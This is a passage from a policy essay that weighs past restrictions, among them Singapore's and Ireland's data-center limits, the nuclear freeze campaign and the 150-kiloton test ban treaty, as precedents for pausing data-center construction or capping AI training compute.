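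A minister announced the end of the pause on March 4, 2022, according to the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia's *Building Green Data Centres* (2022). The government invited companies to compete for a small amount of capacity under strict energy-efficiency requirements, rather than returning to the old rules, and opened applications on July 20, 2022 (IMDA's *Launch of pilot Data Centre Call for Application* (2022), a release from Singapore's media and technology regulator).

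A year later, on July 14, 2023, the government provisionally awarded about 80 megawatts to four bidders (EDB, 2023), enough for two halls the size of the one in the earlier training example. It had received more than 20 bids, according to Mingtiandi's *Singapore picks AirTrunk, Equinix, GDS and Microsoft in data centre pilot programme*. The pause lasted about three to four years, depending on whether one counts to the announcement, the applications or the awards. A second competition, for at least 200 megawatts, stayed open through March 2026, according to Mingtiandi's *Singapore launches application process for 200MW of new data centres*.

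Some of the building moved out of Singapore. Scarce land and strict rules led technology companies to look at sites such as Johor, across the border in Malaysia, according to JD Supra's *Singapore Announces Data Center Capacity Allocation Call*. The pause was one of several reasons, so its own effect is hard to separate. But Heinrich's warning that a freeze sends construction elsewhere was clearly at least partly right in this small country with a willing neighbor.

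In November 2021 Ireland's energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities, told grid operators to offer a data center a connection only if the connection would suit the needs of the electricity system. Ireland never formally adopted a moratorium, which the regulator considered inappropriate and contrary to government policy, but the criteria were so strict that they amounted to one, according to the law firm William Fry's *CRU publishes long-awaited final policy on data centre connections*. They mattered most around Dublin, where data centers are concentrated and the grid is short of capacity.

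The regulator replaced those restrictions on December 12, 2025. Under the new policy, data centers above 10 megavolt-amperes, or roughly 10 megawatts, must be able to generate power on or near the site when needed. New renewable sources must also supply at least 80 percent of a data center's annual demand, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *New Irish Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2026). The Irish Times' *New data centres must generate and supply electricity to wider market* (2025) reports that the on-site generators must also serve the wider market, so they can supply homes in a shortage.

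These terms are expensive. A 40-megawatt hall running constantly uses about 350 gigawatt-hours a year, and its owner would need to get 80 percent of that, about 280 gigawatt-hours, from new renewable sources. That would take about 107 megawatts of wind turbines averaging 30 percent of their maximum output, plus the generators at the site. The trade group Digital Infrastructure Ireland still welcomed the policy and hoped it would end a "four-year de facto moratorium", according to the Irish Examiner's *Data centres must get at least 80% of their energy from renewables*.

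Both pauses ended when the government allowed construction again on terms that favored the public, as Wilson's theory would suggest for a dispute between small groups with a lot at stake. O'Neill and Loughrey's *Re-balancing the digital bargain* describes the Irish policy as a reset of the bargain between the digital economy and the electricity system. After several years without new connections, companies accepted conditions they would probably have fought in 2019. A government can therefore benefit from a freeze even if it expects to lift it.

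The same party has governed Singapore since independence, and the same two large parties led Ireland's government throughout its restrictions, so neither case shows whether a pause can last through a change of government. Officials, rather than voters, decided when each pause would end.

### The nuclear freeze campaign

In the early 1980s, millions of Americans supported a proposal for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Randall Forsberg, an arms-control researcher, had devised it as a first step toward reversing the arms race, according to Politics Outdoors' *Froze and reversed the nuclear arms race?* (2012). Few supporters had seen a nuclear weapon, but they could picture a nuclear war, and the word "freeze" was easy to understand.

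The proposal won nearly everywhere it was on the ballot. Wisconsin voted first, in September 1982, with 76 percent in favor, according to Ballotpedia's *Wisconsin International Nuclear Weapons Reduction Negotiations Advisory Question (September 1982)*. Nine more states voted on November 2. Only Arizona rejected the freeze, and California narrowly approved it, with 52 percent in favor. The freeze also won in the District of Columbia and in all but three of the 37 cities and counties that voted, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*.

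These votes typically asked state officials to send the federal government a message. They could not impose a freeze, because a state has no authority over nuclear weapons. Towns that restrict data centers are in a much stronger position because they control their own zoning.

Support for the nuclear freeze was also lower at the ballot box than in polls. Five national polls in 1983 found an average of 72 percent in favor and 20 percent opposed, or 78 percent support among people who took a side. In the fall 1982 votes, about 60 percent of some 18 million voters were in favor, according to the antinuclear group Nukewatch. The votes covered only about a third of the national electorate, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, the nuclear freeze did considerably worse than its polls, while the data-center measures of 2026 did slightly better than theirs. Opponents may find it easier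 to reduce support for restricting a distant danger during a campaign than support for keeping out a nearby building.

President Reagan led the opposition. He argued that a halt would lock the United States into inferiority, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *A strong vote for nuclear freeze*. The Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* challenged the assumption that the superpowers were in an arms race that endangered the world. Opponents of an AI pause now make much the same arguments about China and the likelihood of catastrophe.

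The campaign won delays and a symbolic vote in Congress. Legislators held up money for the MX missile in December 1982. *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan* (Cockburn and Ridgeway, 1983) called this the first successful rebellion against a major weapons program in American history, but acknowledged that the votes did not reject the missile outright. The government later deployed it. The House passed a nonbinding freeze resolution in May 1983, but the Senate rejected one that October. In 1984 Reagan won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported a freeze. Most voters apparently agreed with the campaign but still chose the president who opposed it. A data-center freeze can likewise have majority support without deciding many votes.

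Admirers of the freeze campaign credit it with pushing Reagan into arms talks. In spring 1982, the White House set up an interdepartmental group to counter the campaign's influence on public opinion, according to the scholarly chapter *The SDI a further challenge for the US anti-nuclear movement*. Reagan proposed talks on long-range nuclear weapons that May. They opened in late June, less than three weeks after about a million people gathered in New York's Central Park to demand a freeze.

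Other evidence weakens the claim. Talks on medium-range missiles began in November 1981, before any state had voted and while protests in Europe still concerned the administration more than the American campaign did. Soviet negotiators walked out two years later. The two countries did not agree to eliminate those missiles until December 1987, after Mikhail Gorbachev had taken power in Moscow and the American campaign had faded. In 1983 Reagan also offered the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down incoming missiles, as an alternative to a freeze.

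The campaign therefore probably made the administration negotiate sooner and sound more conciliatory, but probably had little effect on the terms of the 1987 treaty. Advocates of an AI pause could hope for a similar indirect effect. Some heads of AI companies already want international cooperation, and public pressure might get governments to start talks without producing a cap.

### The 150-kiloton limit

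The Threshold Test Ban Treaty is the closest of these precedents to a compute cap because, like a limit on FLOP, it uses a single technical number to restrict the development of more powerful systems. President Nixon and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed it on July 3, 1974. It prohibits underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, though few voters could have explained why that number was chosen.

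Politicians chose the treaty's numerical limit. According to Timerbaev (2007), in *On the "Threshold" Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76*, negotiators left a blank for it in the text, and Nixon and Brezhnev were to settle it in person. Both governments wanted an agreement for broader political reasons. The treaty lasted even though the number was arbitrary, which is mildly encouraging for a compute cap.

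The limit barred tests above 150 kilotons, and both countries had conducted many of these in the previous decade, according to *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, a 1976 White House paper. But they could continue testing smaller weapons, and supporters of a complete test ban complained that the limit was too high. The pause at 10^25 FLOP would restrict AI developers much more than this limit restricted weapons testing.

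The negotiators also had to close a loophole, because a government could have disguised a large weapons test as a peaceful nuclear explosion, which countries then used for purposes such as digging canals. A companion treaty, signed on May 28, 1976, after 18 months of talks, applied the same 150-kiloton limit to each peaceful explosion. Officials enforcing a compute cap would face similar problems, such as a developer dividing a long training run into several shorter ones.

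Neither country ratified the treaty for years, but in 1976 each announced that it would observe the limit, according to FAS's *TTBT*. The main dispute was over verification. Seismologists can estimate a test's yield from the ground's shaking, but the estimate depends on the type of rock, because hard rock carries the shock better than soft rock. If estimates could be wrong by a factor of two, a lawful 150-kiloton test might look like 75 to 300 kilotons. In the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations, and many seismologists disagreed.

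The two governments settled the dispute by measuring each other's explosions on site. They opened new talks in November 1987 and conducted joint experiments at their test sites. In the main method, engineers bury a cable near the device and calculate the yield from how fast the blast crushes it. The governments agreed on new verification rules in June 1990, and the treaty took effect on December 11 of that year, more than 16 years after Nixon and Brezhnev had signed it. Inspectors may also visit test sites, and each country may monitor the other's tests with seismic instruments, according to the Arms Control Association.

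A national compute cap would be easier to verify than the treaty was, because a government can order domestic companies to hand over their records. An international cap would have the same problem as the treaty, since outsiders can't tell training from other work without access to the site.

The 150-kiloton limit lasted through the presidencies of Ford, Carter, Reagan and George H.W. Bush. Reagan kept it even though he distrusted Soviet compliance. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says it still restricts American and Russian tests. The test-ban treaty and its companion treaty both renew for five-year periods unless one side gives notice, and neither country may leave the companion treaty while the test-ban treaty is in force, according to NTI's *PNE Treaty*.

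The limit's long survival is not very impressive. The last Soviet test took place in October 1990, before the treaty formally took effect, and the last American test in September 1992, so the limit has not restricted either country's testing for more than three decades. While they were still testing, each country had a reason to comply that a domestic cap doesn't provide, since a country that broke the limit could expect its rival to do the same.

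### Renewal, prices and visibility

| Restriction | When it applied | If nobody acts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's nuclear ban | Since 1976 | Continues | Still law |
| Congress's offshore ban | Fiscal years 1982–2008 | Lapses each year | Lapsed after a price spike |
| Singapore's pause | 2019–2022 | Continues | Competition for limited capacity |
| Ireland's connection limits | 2021–2025 | Continue | Data centers must bring new power supply |
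| Nuclear weapons freeze | Never | – | Advisory votes only |
| 150-kiloton limit | Observed from 1976, in force since 1990 | Renews every five years | Still in force |

Whether a restriction needs renewal explains how long it lasted better than anything else in the table. The two restrictions that still exist continue unless someone acts to end them, while the offshore ban needed a new vote every year. Like California's ban, S. 4214 has no end date and depends on conditions that may never be met. The one-year freezes popular with state legislators are closer to the offshore ban, since they need a new vote to continue. However, continuing by default did not protect the limits in Singapore and Ireland, or Abbott's pause in Texas, because officials could lift them without a legislative vote.

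A price shock ended the offshore ban, which restricted the supply of something that had become expensive. A rise in electricity prices would probably help a data-center freeze, because a freeze holds down demand for electricity. California's nuclear ban restricted electricity supply, but it survived the rolling blackouts of the state's power crisis in 2000 and 2001.

The closer equivalent of the 2008 gasoline shock would be a jump in the price of AI services. If millions of people and businesses depended on AI and its price suddenly doubled, opponents of a freeze could blame the shortage of data centers. A cap on training compute would be less vulnerable to this argument, since it would free some chips to run existing models.

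Visibility has no consistent relationship with how long these restrictions lasted. The restrictions on California's reactors and on the yield of underground tests both survived, though only the reactors were easy to see. The offshore ban lapsed even though coastal voters understood it well. The nuclear freeze was the most widely understood proposal, but it never became law. Visibility seems to help supporters organize and win votes, but it cannot keep a restriction in force without legal authority and a favorable renewal rule.

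### How much five cases can show

Five cases cannot establish a general rule, especially when they differ in so many respects. The two restrictions still in force continue by default, but one applied to an industry that had largely stopped wanting to build, and the other to two governments that later stopped testing. These facts could explain the restrictions' survival just as well as the renewal rule does. The cases are also famous ones rather than a random sample, so forgotten, short-lived restrictions are missing.

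It is better to look at every restriction of one type, such as state bans on new nuclear plants. New Jersey recently became the sixth state in a decade to fully repeal its ban, according to Kaufman's *New Jersey becomes second state this year to lift its nuclear moratorium*. Governor Mikie Sherrill had campaigned on expanding nuclear power. Bloomberg Government's *NJ Opens Door to Nuclear, as NY Lawmakers Weigh Hitting Pause* lists eight states that still have moratoriums, including California, plus New York, where the moratorium covers only a few counties.

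If those lists are complete, 14 states had broad nuclear moratoriums a decade ago, and six of them (43 percent, or about 5 percent a year) have since repealed theirs. This makes California's ban look less typical than it does on its own. These laws can last for decades and then be repealed fairly quickly when a state decides it needs more power.

There is no similar set of cases for numerical limits on a technology, only the test-ban treaty, which left both countries free to continue most of their program. None of the five cases involved a limit set well below what companies were already doing, as a cap at 10^25 FLOP would be.
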